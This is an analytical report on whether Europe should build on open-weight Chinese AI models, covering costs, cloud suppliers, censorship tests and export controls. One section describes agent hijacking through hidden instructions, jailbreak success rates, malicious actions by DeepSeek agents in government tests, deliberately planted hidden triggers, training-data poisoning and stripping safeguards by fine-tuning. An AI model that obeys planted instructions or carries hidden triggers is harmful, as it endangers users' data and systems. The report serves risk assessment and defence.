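The €422 billion total is rough because its items cover different periods. It is an estimate of what Europe needs, and most of the money would have to come from private investors. Le Maistre (2026), in *EC bigs up its tech sovereignty 'package'*, saw no sign of capital commitments. Spread over ten years, the total is about €42 billion a year, roughly a twentieth of what Tsai expects the hyperscalers to invest in 2026.

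Open source accounts for less than half a per cent of the total. The Commission may still agree with Tsai, since downloading models is cheap and the money goes on infrastructure, which he also sets as a condition.

Europe may run short of grid connections before money. Data centres use about 2.5 per cent of the EU's electricity today, according to The National (2026), and Kapoor expects them to account for around 10 per cent of the growth in demand to 2030. One planned German data centre will draw as much power as 600,000 households and employ about 120 people. Irish voters may not accept the effect on electricity prices for long. Saari and Wu report that Ireland's regulator projects household prices will rise by 8 to 21 per cent over five years, largely because of data centres, while prices for the largest users fall by 14 per cent.

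### Training a model costs far more than running one

Tsai told Europe to do both, but the costs are very different. A ministry with 20,000 employees that wanted an AI assistant for all of them could use Qwen3.5-397B, the older open model that fits on a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips.

Saari and Wu cite average prices from 2025 for renting such a server, with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips: $98 an hour from a hyperscaler and $34 from a neocloud. Current prices may differ. Suppose that at the busiest moment 2 per cent of the staff, or 400 people, are waiting for an answer, and that one server can handle 100 of them. The ministry then needs four servers, plus a spare. At the neocloud's price, a year costs

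5 servers × 8,760 hours × $34 ≈ $1.5 million,

or about $75 per employee. From the hyperscaler it costs $4.3 million. The ministry also has to pay people to look after the system, but this is a small expense for a government and an ordinary one for a large company.

Training a model the size of Alibaba's largest takes about 2.3 × 10²⁵ calculations, if the earlier guess of 40 trillion training tokens is right. One H100 would need about 16 million hours to do this, assuming it performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second. At $4.25 per chip-hour, an eighth of the neocloud's price, training would cost $68 million, enough to pay for the ministry's servers for 45 years. To finish in three months, the country would need about 7,400 chips at once.

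Even $68 million covers only a successful final run with a known recipe. A laboratory also pays for experiments, failed runs, data and staff, and must pay for them again for the next model. In The Straits Times' *Where is Europe's AI boom?* (2026), the columnist Soumaya Keynes mentions roughly €800 billion over three years for an EU frontier model, though she doesn't take the idea very seriously. That is more than ten thousand times the cost of the run, presumably because it would pay for an industry able to catch up with the leaders.

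Most European governments could therefore run open models, but training frontier models is much riskier. This helps Tsai's case, because a country that downloads a model doesn't have to pay to train it. European public spending has tended to favour training instead. Saari and Wu describe a "handover blindness" in which the EU pays for computers to train models, and the developers then run the finished models on American clouds. A country that took Tsai's advice would need most of its machines to run models.

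### Europe's neoclouds

A customer might share Tsai's optimism about neoclouds because of the price difference. Saari and Wu studied 13 neoclouds that operate or plan to operate in Europe. Eight are based in the EU, including Nebius in the Netherlands, Verda in Finland, and Scaleway and Mistral Compute in France. The others include Nscale, from Britain, and the American companies CoreWeave and Crusoe. The study also covers six older European cloud companies that are moving into AI, such as OVHcloud and Hetzner.

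The 19 companies depend heavily on Nvidia. About 78 per cent of them have partnerships with it, which can bring early access to chips and sometimes investment. Nvidia also runs a marketplace that pools computing capacity from many providers, so it is starting to compete with its customers for the more profitable services.

Most European neoclouds borrow against their chips, which lose value quickly because Nvidia releases a new product every 12 to 18 months. To repay the loans, they must keep their machines busy almost all the time. Mistral, for example, borrowed $830 million for a data centre near Paris. It has partnered with MGX, a state-backed fund from the United Arab Emirates, on a much larger one.

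Hospitals and ministries don't have enough work to keep these machines busy, so the largest neoclouds rent capacity to the hyperscalers. Contracts with Microsoft and computing for OpenAI make up 62 to 77 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue. The Next Web reports that Nscale supplies AI chips at a site in the Portuguese port of Sines where Microsoft leases capacity.

Public money meant to support technological independence can also end up funding hyperscalers' projects. Saari and Wu describe how European and Italian public investors put €200 million into a data-centre fund for that purpose and helped finance a hyperscaler's project near Milan.

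A hospital that rents from Verda or Scaleway still gets much of what Tsai promised, because its data stay in Europe and its supplier is subject to European courts. But the supplier could go bankrupt if Microsoft cut its orders, and would need American chips to expand. Saari and Wu expect many neoclouds to disappear or merge, so the hospital should ask what would happen to its service if its supplier did.

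### Do open models weaken the cloud companies?

The economist Cecilia Rikap thinks people who worry about AI focus too much on the models and too little on the cloud. In the Green European Journal interview *Freeing Europe from Cloud Giants* (2026), she compares the cloud to a supermarket where companies rent software, data and computing without getting access to the code. She argues that Nvidia and TSMC each dominate one market, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google can see and influence much of the economy, and that even Nvidia's chips end up in their data centres.

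Her argument applies to open models as well. A hyperscaler can offer Qwen alongside its closed models and charge for the machines, storage and security software used with it. A customer who switches from an American model to a Chinese one this way still pays the American cloud company, which can close the customer's account. Free models might even help the hyperscalers, because they leave customers more money for computing.

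Supporters of open models reply that these models make it easier to leave a supplier. Companies are adopting them partly to avoid being locked in to one supplier, according to Futuriom's *Neocloud Infrastructure Trends from the RAISE Summit* (2026). The ministry in the example could copy the same weights to a neocloud, run the same software and save $2.8 million a year. With a closed model, it can move only to a provider that the model's maker has approved.

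The reply is right about the model, but a customer would have to move more than the model. The ministry's documents, login system and staff training may all be tied to one cloud, and hyperscalers attract start-ups with free computing credits. A hyperscaler probably couldn't charge almost three times as much for roughly the same server if customers could switch easily, though large customers are likely to negotiate discounts.

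European providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022, according to the European Commission, and hasn't changed since. Open models improved enormously in that time. The figure covers all cloud services, so the share for AI services could have changed, but it suggests that good open models alone don't reduce the hyperscalers' dominance. They do let a customer switch providers if the rest of its system is portable.

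### What smaller countries can do

Tsai said in Dubai that building all this is for large economies. He added that every government should start by finding the right application for AI, Business Today reported. Palihapitiya suggested public health, education and making it easier to renew a driving licence.

Most countries have little choice of supplier. Only 32 host data centres suited to advanced AI development, and more than 150 have none, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. But a driving-licence service doesn't need a data centre on that scale. Renting one eight-chip server costs about $300,000 a year at the neocloud's price, and a small Qwen model runs on a consumer graphics card.

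Buying chips may be better than renting them for a service the country can't do without. At Saari and Wu's illustrative price of $40,000 a chip, eight chips would cost $320,000, about thirteen months' rent. The country would also have to pay for the rest of the server, the electricity and the staff, but no supplier could close its account.

Saari and Wu advise governments to buy slightly older chips, which are much cheaper, and to spend on energy and the grid first, because power lines stay useful even if demand for AI falls. They also recommend pooling demand. The Baltic countries and Poland have tried this with a joint bid for a gigafactory. Countries without the money for that could share a few servers, and each could keep its own copy of the weights in case the arrangement broke down.

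## Are Chinese open models safe to build on?

The best open-weight models are Chinese, and Tsai never showed that they are safe to use. In Paris he recommended having a second supplier, but that doesn't help a hospital find out whether something is wrong with the model on its server.

People who distrust Chinese models have at least four different worries, which they often treat as one. Users' data might end up in China. A model might censor its answers or repeat the Chinese government's positions. Outsiders might find it easy to misuse or manipulate. Its maker might have secretly trained it to misbehave, for instance to write insecure code for certain users.

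| Worry | Does running the model yourself remove it? | Does it apply to American models? |
|---|---|---|
| Data sent to the maker | Yes, with a strict firewall | Yes, to closed ones |
| Bias and censorship | Only in part | Yes, with different biases |
| Weak resistance to manipulation | No | Yes, though the best closed ones resist better |
| Deliberately hidden behaviour | No | Yes, and outsiders can't inspect closed ones |

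The worry about data is the easiest to address, because a downloaded model behind a well-configured firewall sends nothing to its maker. In Global Times' *Europe’s AI ‘awakening moment’* (2026), Yao Xu and Huang Kaiyue of Fudan University in Shanghai rightly insist on distinguishing such models from online services.

### Censorship in the weights

Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", as the American security company CrowdStrike notes in a study of DeepSeek described below. Tests of Chinese models regularly find the effects of this requirement.

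*InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models will help with propaganda campaigns. To distinguish censorship from general caution about political material, it uses 50 claims that are critical of China but true, such as that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 per cent of harmless requests but 18 per cent of requests involving these claims. The gap was 55 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 64 for Kimi K3.

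Some of the censorship happens outside the model. Moonshot's servers blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts in that test before Kimi K3 could answer them, and users who run the weights on their own hardware would avoid this filter. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 with several mostly Western models on 100 questions about topics sensitive in China. DeepSeek's public version gave clearly different answers from the other models, but a copy hosted by Amazon did not. On 100 questions about American politics, neither version stood out.

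Other censorship is in the model's weights. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested R1 with no outside filter. R1 refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. Sometimes it wrote a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning and then replied that it couldn't assist. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models describe Taiwan's status, cites a finding by Naseh and colleagues that R1's censorship persists across languages and passes to smaller models trained on its answers.

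Moving a model to a European data centre doesn't solve the problem either. Mendès France (2026), in *Europe, we have a problem*, collected 4,409 answers in late October, mostly from models offered by European companies. Qwen 3.5, running at the French cloud company OVHcloud, refused or recited Beijing's line about two times in three (77 per cent in English, 44 per cent in French). Asked about 4 June 1989, the day of the Tiananmen massacre, it answered that this "is a normal date in the calendar". Mendès France asked only about subjects that are sensitive in Beijing, so his figures are weak evidence of how well Qwen would write a discharge letter.

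His results for European models are more surprising. When he asked Mistral Medium in Chinese about the camps in Xinjiang, it denied that they existed or just answered "no" 69 times out of 70. It did neither in ten answers in French and English, and American models did so twice in 138 answers. Amália, a model funded by the Portuguese state, answered "no" in 26 of 36 answers to questions about the camps, the Uyghurs, Mao and the shootings of 1989. EuroLLM, the European model Amália is built on, never did.

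Amália's developers used DeepSeek to write some of its safety training data and an Alibaba tool to filter the data. That data is the most likely source of the denials, though a proper test would require retraining Amália without it. If the data is the source, a country can import Chinese censorship into its own model without noticing.

The language of the question matters for other subjects too. CEPA describes an audit by the group Policy Genome, which asked six models from different countries seven questions about the war in Ukraine. DeepSeek was largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin talking points or introduced misleading details. An Estonian ministry that tested a chatbot only in English would miss such answers in Russian.

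Developers can reduce the bias. The Swiss company Infomaniak, whose assistant runs partly on Qwen, says it adds instructions, filters and checks against sources such as Wikipedia. The assistant answered correctly in a few tests by Mendès France. Removing the bias from the model itself seems harder. Lingua Sinica cites a report by the research group China Media Project that found developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove it.

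American models can be politically biased as well. In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Nobody outside can make such a change to a downloaded model. But the model keeps the biases it already has, so a school that wants a history tutor has more reason to avoid Qwen than a hospital that wants summaries does.

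### Manipulation and misuse

Two kinds of attack are common. In jailbreaking, a user words a harmful request so that the model doesn't refuse it. In agent hijacking, an outsider hides instructions in something an AI agent will read. If the Turin hospital let an agent handle its email, a stranger could send a message telling the agent to forward patients' records.

CAISI, the American government's testing centre, tried both attacks in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4). Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails,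 ran malware and gave away passwords. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the announcement to call relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". For a European reader, that argument also applies to American models. The gaps are too large to dismiss just because CAISI measured them, but they concern models that are now more than a year old. NIST's news page shows that CAISI has since evaluated several newer Chinese models. Its July assessment with Britain's AI Security Institute, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), focused on the model's ability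 to attack other people's systems rather than its resistance to attacks.

Running the model yourself doesn't make it more resistant to jailbreaks or hijacking, and you lose any protective filters that an online service adds. You can add your own filters and decide who can use the model. Jailbreaks are a small problem for a hospital whose only users are its doctors, but hijacking is a problem wherever a model reads text from outsiders and can act on it.

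Other models have these weaknesses too. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) tested ten open-weight coding models by placing insecure instructions in the code they were working on. With those instructions, 77 to 92 per cent of completions contained a security flaw of medium or higher severity, compared with 2 to 5 per cent without them. Neither a model's size nor its specialisation in code explained the pattern. *Usability as a Weapon* (2026) found that, across 75 ordinary cases, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote secure code 49 per cent of the time and Google's Gemini-3-Flash 73 per cent. The gap disappeared when the requirements forced a hard choice between security and ease of use. An American model may therefore be safer for everyday coding, but its users need the same precautions.

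Anyone who has a model's weights can also train its safeguards away. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party, puts the cost at a few thousand dollars of computing for a recent model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). The same technique works on American open-weight models, and it mainly helps attackers, who can use it whether or not a hospital has downloaded the model.

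### Does the code get worse when Beijing would disapprove?

CrowdStrike also tested whether changing one phrase about who the code was for affected the security of R1's code. It gave R1 and several other models 50 coding tasks, each with 121 versions of the phrase, and ran each version five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. The other models included two Western open models, which CrowdStrike doesn't name, and a smaller model trained on R1's answers. Another AI model graded the code for security, with 91 per cent accuracy on a sample of 85 answers that a person had also graded.

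When the prompt contained no such phrase, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for a Western open model, according to Lawfare. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, R1's figure rose to 27.2 per cent. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent, though it is closer to 43 per cent.

The rise is less dramatic as a count. Each version of the phrase produced 50 × 5 = 250 answers, so 27.2 per cent means 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 normally. With 120 phrases to try, roughly two would probably show a rise that large by chance. But the result is more convincing because CrowdStrike found significant effects for mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, which are the topics one would expect.

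*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by gersonkroiz, reports experiments that failed to repeat the result. Politically sensitive phrases had no clear effect, but in one experiment R1 wrote vulnerable code about 85 per cent of the time without them, which left little room for an increase. The experimenters also warn that CrowdStrike omitted many details of its method and that they have no background in security, so their failure is only weak evidence against the effect.

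Booz Allen, a large American defence contractor, ran a similar test in May 2026. Its report *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compares four Chinese models with Claude Opus 4.6. When Booz Allen told the models that the code was for an American federal agency, the vulnerability score rose by 130 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, 20 per cent for MiniMax M2.5 and 5 per cent for DeepSeek V4-Pro. It stayed the same for Kimi K2.5 and fell by 18 per cent for Claude.

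The alarming figure for Qwen may rest on very little data. According to Booz Allen's technical appendix, the company made 3,389 test runs but, because of refusals, scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities. Spread evenly over five models and 27 phrases, those scored runs would come to fewer than eight per combination, though the company repeated key tests up to 15 times. It gives no margins of error for the percentages.

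Booz Allen also states in the appendix that every Chinese model refused tasks directed against China "in all cases" while accepting matching tasks about Russia. Yet the highest average refusal rate in its chart is 80 per cent. The Chinese models probably treat the two countries differently, but less consistently than the company claims.

It's also unclear how far the results apply to downloaded models. Booz Allen lists local hosting among the conditions it varied, but a representative told Fox News that the team had used the Chinese models online. In the same article, the AI researcher Lennart Heim calls the study credible but doubts that the difference in security is large in practice. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London says the evidence doesn't support the report's stronger claims, partly because real officials wouldn't tell a model that they work for the FBI. Heim replies, in effect,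 that they may not need to, because an AI agent reads the files it works on, and a licence notice at the top of a file often names the agency that owns it.

Neither company claims to have found sabotage. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train R1 to write insecure code. Political training may have taught the model to associate words like "Uyghurs" with bad things in general, and insecure code could be a side effect. Booz Allen says it has no proof of intent, and Heim finds deliberate triggers of this kind "pretty implausible".

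No public evidence shows hidden sabotage in any released Chinese model. The House committees' report has a classified annex, so the American government may know more than it has published. Deliberate censorship is to be expected, however, because Chinese law practically requires it.

### Why tests can't rule out a hidden trigger

An accidental weakness changes the average, so testers can find it if they run enough tests. A tester needs roughly 400 answers with the phrase and 400 without it to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 19 to 27 per cent. Booz Allen points out that most companies try each prompt only once before they buy.

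A deliberate trigger is much harder to find because its designer can pick something no tester would think of. Heim mentions an experiment in which Anthropic trained models to behave normally until a condition was met, such as a particular year, and then to write insecure code. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are

10,000³ = 10¹²

possible sequences, and trying them all at a thousand per second would take about 32 years. A tester who runs 30,000 random prompts without a failure can be 95 per cent confident that the model fails on fewer than one in 10,000 prompts of that kind. That gives no assurance about a prompt designed to be unusual.

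Open weights have a real advantage here because developers can look inside the model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a method that compares the internal activity of two models and picks out patterns found in only one. Without being told what to look for, it found a pattern linked to agreement with the Chinese government in DeepSeek-R1 and also in Qwen3. The researchers then used 30 neutrally worded questions to measure how strongly the pattern affected the answers. The method works for behaviour that ordinary text brings out, but if a trigger never appears in the text under study, there is nothing to compare.

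Other methods have similar limits. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses 80 questions on each of 12 topics, from the Great Leap Forward to Xi Jinping, to study how to get facts out of Chinese models that withhold them. The researchers knew which topics to ask about, unlike someone looking for a secret trigger. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) describes a two-stage check for hidden behaviour in LoRA additions to a model. It could help a company that downloads someone else's fine-tuned version of Qwen, but there is much more to check in the original Qwen weights.

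None of these problems is unique to China. Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in October 2025 that planting about 250 documents in the training data was enough to give models a hidden, though harmless, trigger. So an outsider could conceivably plant a trigger in an American model without its maker knowing. European customers of a closed model can't examine its weights to look for one.

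Organisations that build on these models can limit the damage from a hidden trigger. A model that summarises medical notes on a disconnected server can at worst write a bad summary, which a doctor may notice. A model that writes software for the power grid could leave flaws that stay in use for years, so its code needs an independent security review, whatever country the model comes from.

### What the EU is testing

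The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), confirmed in October 2026 that they were running their own tests of Chinese open-weight models, according to a Politico report relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*.

The JRC is studying the abilities, limits and risks of Chinese models alongside leading American and European ones. It runs the Chinese models on its own secure computers and hasn't asked their makers for special access. A Commission official said safety and security were not the main focus, and the Commission doesn't plan to use the models in its daily work. ENISA is testing "a couple" of Chinese models and already has access to advanced models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

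Neither body appears to have published results by early December. The two bodies are also building a platform, due by the end of the year, where sectors such as energy and health can try AI tools on mock networks. The platform may be more useful to a hospital than a general verdict on Qwen, because the risks depend heavily on what the model is connected to.

### Country labels or product tests?

Those who want to keep Chinese models out of public systems often compare them to Huawei's telecoms equipment. American carriers bought it because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The House committees think AI could be worse, because people can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Booz Allen wants to ban untrusted models from government and critical infrastructure, but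 it has a financial interest in raising concern because it sells the kind of evaluation it says America needs.

Some Europeans share the concern. In *European AI Sovereignty Instead of Chinese Models*, Küsters replies to an Economist article that urged Europe to be pragmatic about models such as DeepSeek. He accepts openness but argues that the choice of partner raises fundamental security questions. EU DisinfoLab's *Can European software built on cheap Chinese AI models be trusted?* draws on a report for Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency and warns that developers are quietly building Chinese propaganda into their products.

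Yao and Huang, by contrast, want "evidence, testing and application-specific rules, not political labels" and say that excluding suppliers by nationality would replace technological dependence with political isolation. They object to the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act because its higher levels of sovereignty depend partly on a supplier's ownership and even the nationality of its staff. Their essay appeared in Global Times, which belongs to the Chinese Communist Party's main newspaper group. But Olejnik, who has no such connection, also opposes a ban on open models.

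The Huawei comparison is only partly right. A phone network depends on its supplier for years of updates and repairs, while a downloaded model can run without anything more from Alibaba. But the committees are right that models are harder to trace, which is a good reason to make suppliers disclose which model a product uses. Mendès France found that none of the European hosts he checked warned their customers about bias in the Chinese models they offer.

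Yao and Huang are right about the risks that tests can measure. Nobody could have learned from a country label that Kimi K2.5 did better than Qwen3-Coder in Booz Allen's test, or that Mistral Medium, when answering in Chinese, denies the Xinjiang camps. But their rule doesn't work for hidden triggers, because no test can rule them out. For that risk, a buyer has to consider who made the model and what they might gain from sabotage, and it seems reasonable for a defence ministry to count the maker's government against the product. The same reasoning would lead a cautious European ministry to distrust some American models too.

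A government that rejects Chinese models for all uses can still follow Tsai's advice, but only with much weaker models than the ones that make his advice attractive.

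## Why do Chinese companies give models away, and will they go on?

Europe can keep the Chinese models it has already downloaded, but it will get better ones only if Chinese companies keep publishing them. These companies spend enormous sums training models and then give them away, so they presumably benefit in some other way, and whether they continue depends on what that benefit is.

### What Alibaba earns from a free model

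Tsai explained Alibaba's reasons in Dubai in February 2026. According to Alibaba Group's summary, he said that companies that only develop models struggle to make money from open ones, but full-stack companies such as Alibaba and Google can earn it in other ways, for example by renting out computing power. Qwen is free, he said, but Alibaba gets paid because "people are training, developing and running inference for their models on our infrastructure."

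Alibaba's cloud business is growing fast. 饶 (2026) gives the company's results for the quarter to September in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, a Tencent News article. The dollar amounts below use the exchange rate in Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth*.

| July to September 2026 | Amount | Compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue | $9.1 billion | up 53% |
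| AI products, within cloud revenue | $2.7 billion | more than doubled |
| Cloud profit (adjusted) | $1.3 billion | up 121% |
| Loss on the AI laboratory and apps | $1.6 billion | about three times as large |
| Capital spending | $7.5 billion | up 60% |

The $1.6 billion loss includes the cost of running the Qwen chatbot for consumers, so not all of it comes from giving models away. But it exceeds what the whole cloud division earned, which includes income from ordinary services such as storage.

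Alibaba's cash flow is a better guide to the cost of AI than its overall profit, which has swung widely. Profit fell 75% in the June quarter, according to Reuters' *Alibaba profit falls 75% after ramping up AI infrastructure spending* (August 2026). In the September quarter, net profit was three times what it had been a year earlier, but mostly because Alibaba's stakes in other companies had gained value. After capital spending, $5.1 billion more left the company than came in, and chief executive Eddie Wu (吴泳铭) expects cash flow on this measure to turn positive only in the second half of 2028.

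Alibaba also sold HK$80 billion (about $10 billion) of new shares in August to pay for AI. Wu wants the cloud business to earn more than $100 billion from outside customers in 2030. It now takes in about $36 billion a year, some of it from Alibaba's own businesses, so it would have to grow by at least 29 per cent a year for four years. With that target, Alibaba has to care whether people who use Qwen become customers.

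Many companies that use a free model don't rent computing from its developer, because rival clouds can offer the model too. Suppose Alibaba could sell access to a closed model to 100 companies and make $10,000 from each, or $1 million in all. If it publishes the model instead, 2,000 companies use it. If one in ten of them rents computing from Alibaba, at a profit of $6,000 each, Alibaba makes $1.2 million, which is more than it would make from the closed model. If only one in twenty does, it makes $600,000 and would have done better to keep the model closed.

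The numbers are invented, but two things follow from how the calculation works. First, Alibaba has a reason to stop other clouds from offering its models without paying for them, and the licence on its largest open model does this for hosts with more than $50 million in revenue. Second, the better a model is, the more customers will pay for access to it, so Alibaba should be most willing to give away its small models and least willing to give away its best one.

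### Alibaba's cloud in Europe

On 23 September, two weeks before Tsai spoke in Turin, Euronews' *Alibaba's AI push reaches deeper into Europe with new cloud regions* (2026) reported that Alibaba would open cloud regions (groups of data centres that each serve one area) in Finland, the Netherlands and Turkey. Alibaba already had or had announced three regions in Europe. At the event where it announced the new ones, it also presented a more powerful AI chip and plans for much larger Qwen models.

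When Tsai told Europeans to run models on machines in Europe, his company was preparing to rent them those machines. However, Wu told investors in November that governments were changing their rules on computing power, which would affect Alibaba's data-centre plans at home and abroad. According to 饶, Wu said the company might lower its long-term targets.

A hospital that runs Qwen in Alibaba's Finnish cloud region will again depend on a foreign supplier that could close its account. A 2017 Chinese law also obliges Chinese organisations to help the state's intelligence services. European privacy law would still forbid handing over patients' records, but the hospital would be relying on Alibaba to obey that law rather than the Chinese one. Europeans have long had the same worry about American clouds.

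If the hospital uses an open model such as Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B and keeps its own copy of the weights, it can at least move to a Finnish neocloud once it finds one with enough chips and permission to offer the model. It can't do this with Qwen4-Max, because only Alibaba has the weights.

The hospital could also become dependent again without deciding to. It might start with the small Qwen4 model on its own machine and build its software around it. If the doctors want something better a year later, the easiest upgrade would be Qwen4-Max, which accepts the same kind of instructions, but the hospital would then be renting a model it doesn't control. Alibaba gives away small models and sells large ones, so it presumably hopes this will happen often.

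### Other reasons for openness

Cloud income can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their best models and have no large cloud business.

Competition within China probably matters more for them. Robin Li, the founder of the search company Baidu, argued in 2024 that open models would fall further and further behind closed ones. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, and in June Baidu published the weights of its Ernie 4.5. Once a rival gives away a good model, a company can't charge much for a similar one, so it loses little by publishing it. This competition can keep models open for years, but only as long as somebody keeps publishing a model close to the best.

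Another common explanation is that Chinese businesses are reluctant to pay for software, so a Chinese lab gives up less income by giving its models away than an American one would. This is less convincing now that the labs have many foreign customers. Moonshot clearly expects some people to pay, since it charges as much per token for Kimi K3.1 Pro as OpenAI does for GPT-6.1 Sol.

Openness also helps companies recruit. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company loses little by publishing and that engineers find it rewarding when others build on their work. He described open source as more cultural than commercial. This motive could outlast the commercial ones, though it may be weaker at a large listed company such as Alibaba.

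The chip shortage gives Chinese companies another reason to release their models. Tsai agreed in Turin that scarcity had made these companies inventive, but that better explains why their models are cheap to run than why they are free. A company without enough chips to serve the world can publish its weights and let users run them on their own hardware. This reason will weaken if the shortage eases. Alibaba plans to start selling its next AI chip, the Zhenwu V900, in the first quarter of 2027, and Wu expects the supply of Alibaba's own chips to keep growing through 2028.

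The Chinese government approves of companies giving models away. The Commerce Ministry told reporters in October that encouraging open source was one of the aims of its policy on AI exports. Tsai said the government wants foreigners to adopt Chinese technology. If so, it has a reason to keep that technology free for longer than a company would, but it can also reverse its policy, which would affect every company at once.

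Tsai's comparison with a university that gives financial aid fits Alibaba better than he may have intended, because such a university still charges full fees to students who can afford them. Similarly, Alibaba lets schools and hospitals use its largest open model for free but requires big cloud companies to ask for a separate licence.

### Which Qwen models are open?

Alibaba's recent releases look roughly as the invented example would predict.

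| Model | Released | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Closed |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Early 2026 | Open, Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | Open, Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | August 2026 | Open, with limits on large hosts |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 2026 | Open, with stricter limits |
| Qwen4-Max | Unveiled September 2026 | Closed |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | December 2026 | Open, Apache 2.0 |

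Alibaba releases its small models under a licence that allows almost anything. It keeps its Max models closed, apart from the version of Qwen3.8-Max that it published in August 2026. That release helped Tsai's argument, since a country could now download something close to Alibaba's best model. But by the time he spoke in October, Alibaba had unveiled Qwen4-Max, whose weights it has kept closed.

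Alibaba may still publish Qwen4-Max, perhaps once it has a better model to sell. If it did the same with each top model, a country that can wait would lose little, because it would get each one a generation late.

Meta offers a less encouraging precedent. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in an essay praising open-source AI that Meta could afford to give away its Llama models because selling access to them wasn't its business model. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, citing new safety risks. Alibaba sells access to its models, so it has a stronger commercial reason to close them than Meta had.

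Europe could be fairly relaxed if each Chinese company decided alone whether to keep giving its models away. Suppose five laboratories publish their best models and each has an even chance of stopping within two years. If they decide independently, the chance that all five stop is one in 32. The real chance is higher because they watch each other, although a laboratory that stays open while its rivals close gains attention and users. A decision that binds all of them is the more serious danger.

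### China's draft export controls

Chinese officials have been considering such a decision. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, the Commerce Ministry began closed-door talks in June 2026 with companies including Alibaba about limiting foreigners' access to the most advanced models, both open and closed. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

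On 16 October, nine days after Tsai's appearance in Turin, China's Commerce Ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned or restricted technology exports (商务部, 2026). The public could comment until 15 November, but companies had to start registering exports of the technologies on the draft list immediately.

The business magazine Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) says that the export restrictions cover models with more than 2 trillion parameters (roughly, weights). Size may not be the only test, since DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the targets as "top-ranked" models. Some exports would be banned outright, including the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI,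 biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

The controls are lighter for open models. They don't cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A new open release would need a licence, but the ministry says it would grant one automatically, almost as soon as the company applies.

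Suppose the Turin hospital wants a restricted Chinese model. The way it gets the model decides what the rules require:

| How the hospital gets the model | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Downloads weights that are already public | Nothing |
| Downloads weights published in future | The maker gets an automatic licence |
| Uses a closed model over the internet | Nothing |
| Uses a closed model on the maker's own cloud in Europe | The maker can get an automatic licence |
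| Has the maker install a closed model on the hospital's servers | The maker needs an ordinary export licence |

The last three rows are a problem for anyone who wants sovereignty. The draft makes closed models easiest to sell to foreigners under the arrangement that leaves the buyers most dependent, and hardest to sell as copies the buyers could run themselves. In June, Washington stopped foreigners from using a closed model at all, whereas Beijing would let them use one but would control whether they may hold a copy.

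So far the rules don't seem to have stopped open releases. On 22 October a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to publish models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 were public by the same day. In December Alibaba published its small Qwen4 model, which is far below the size limit.

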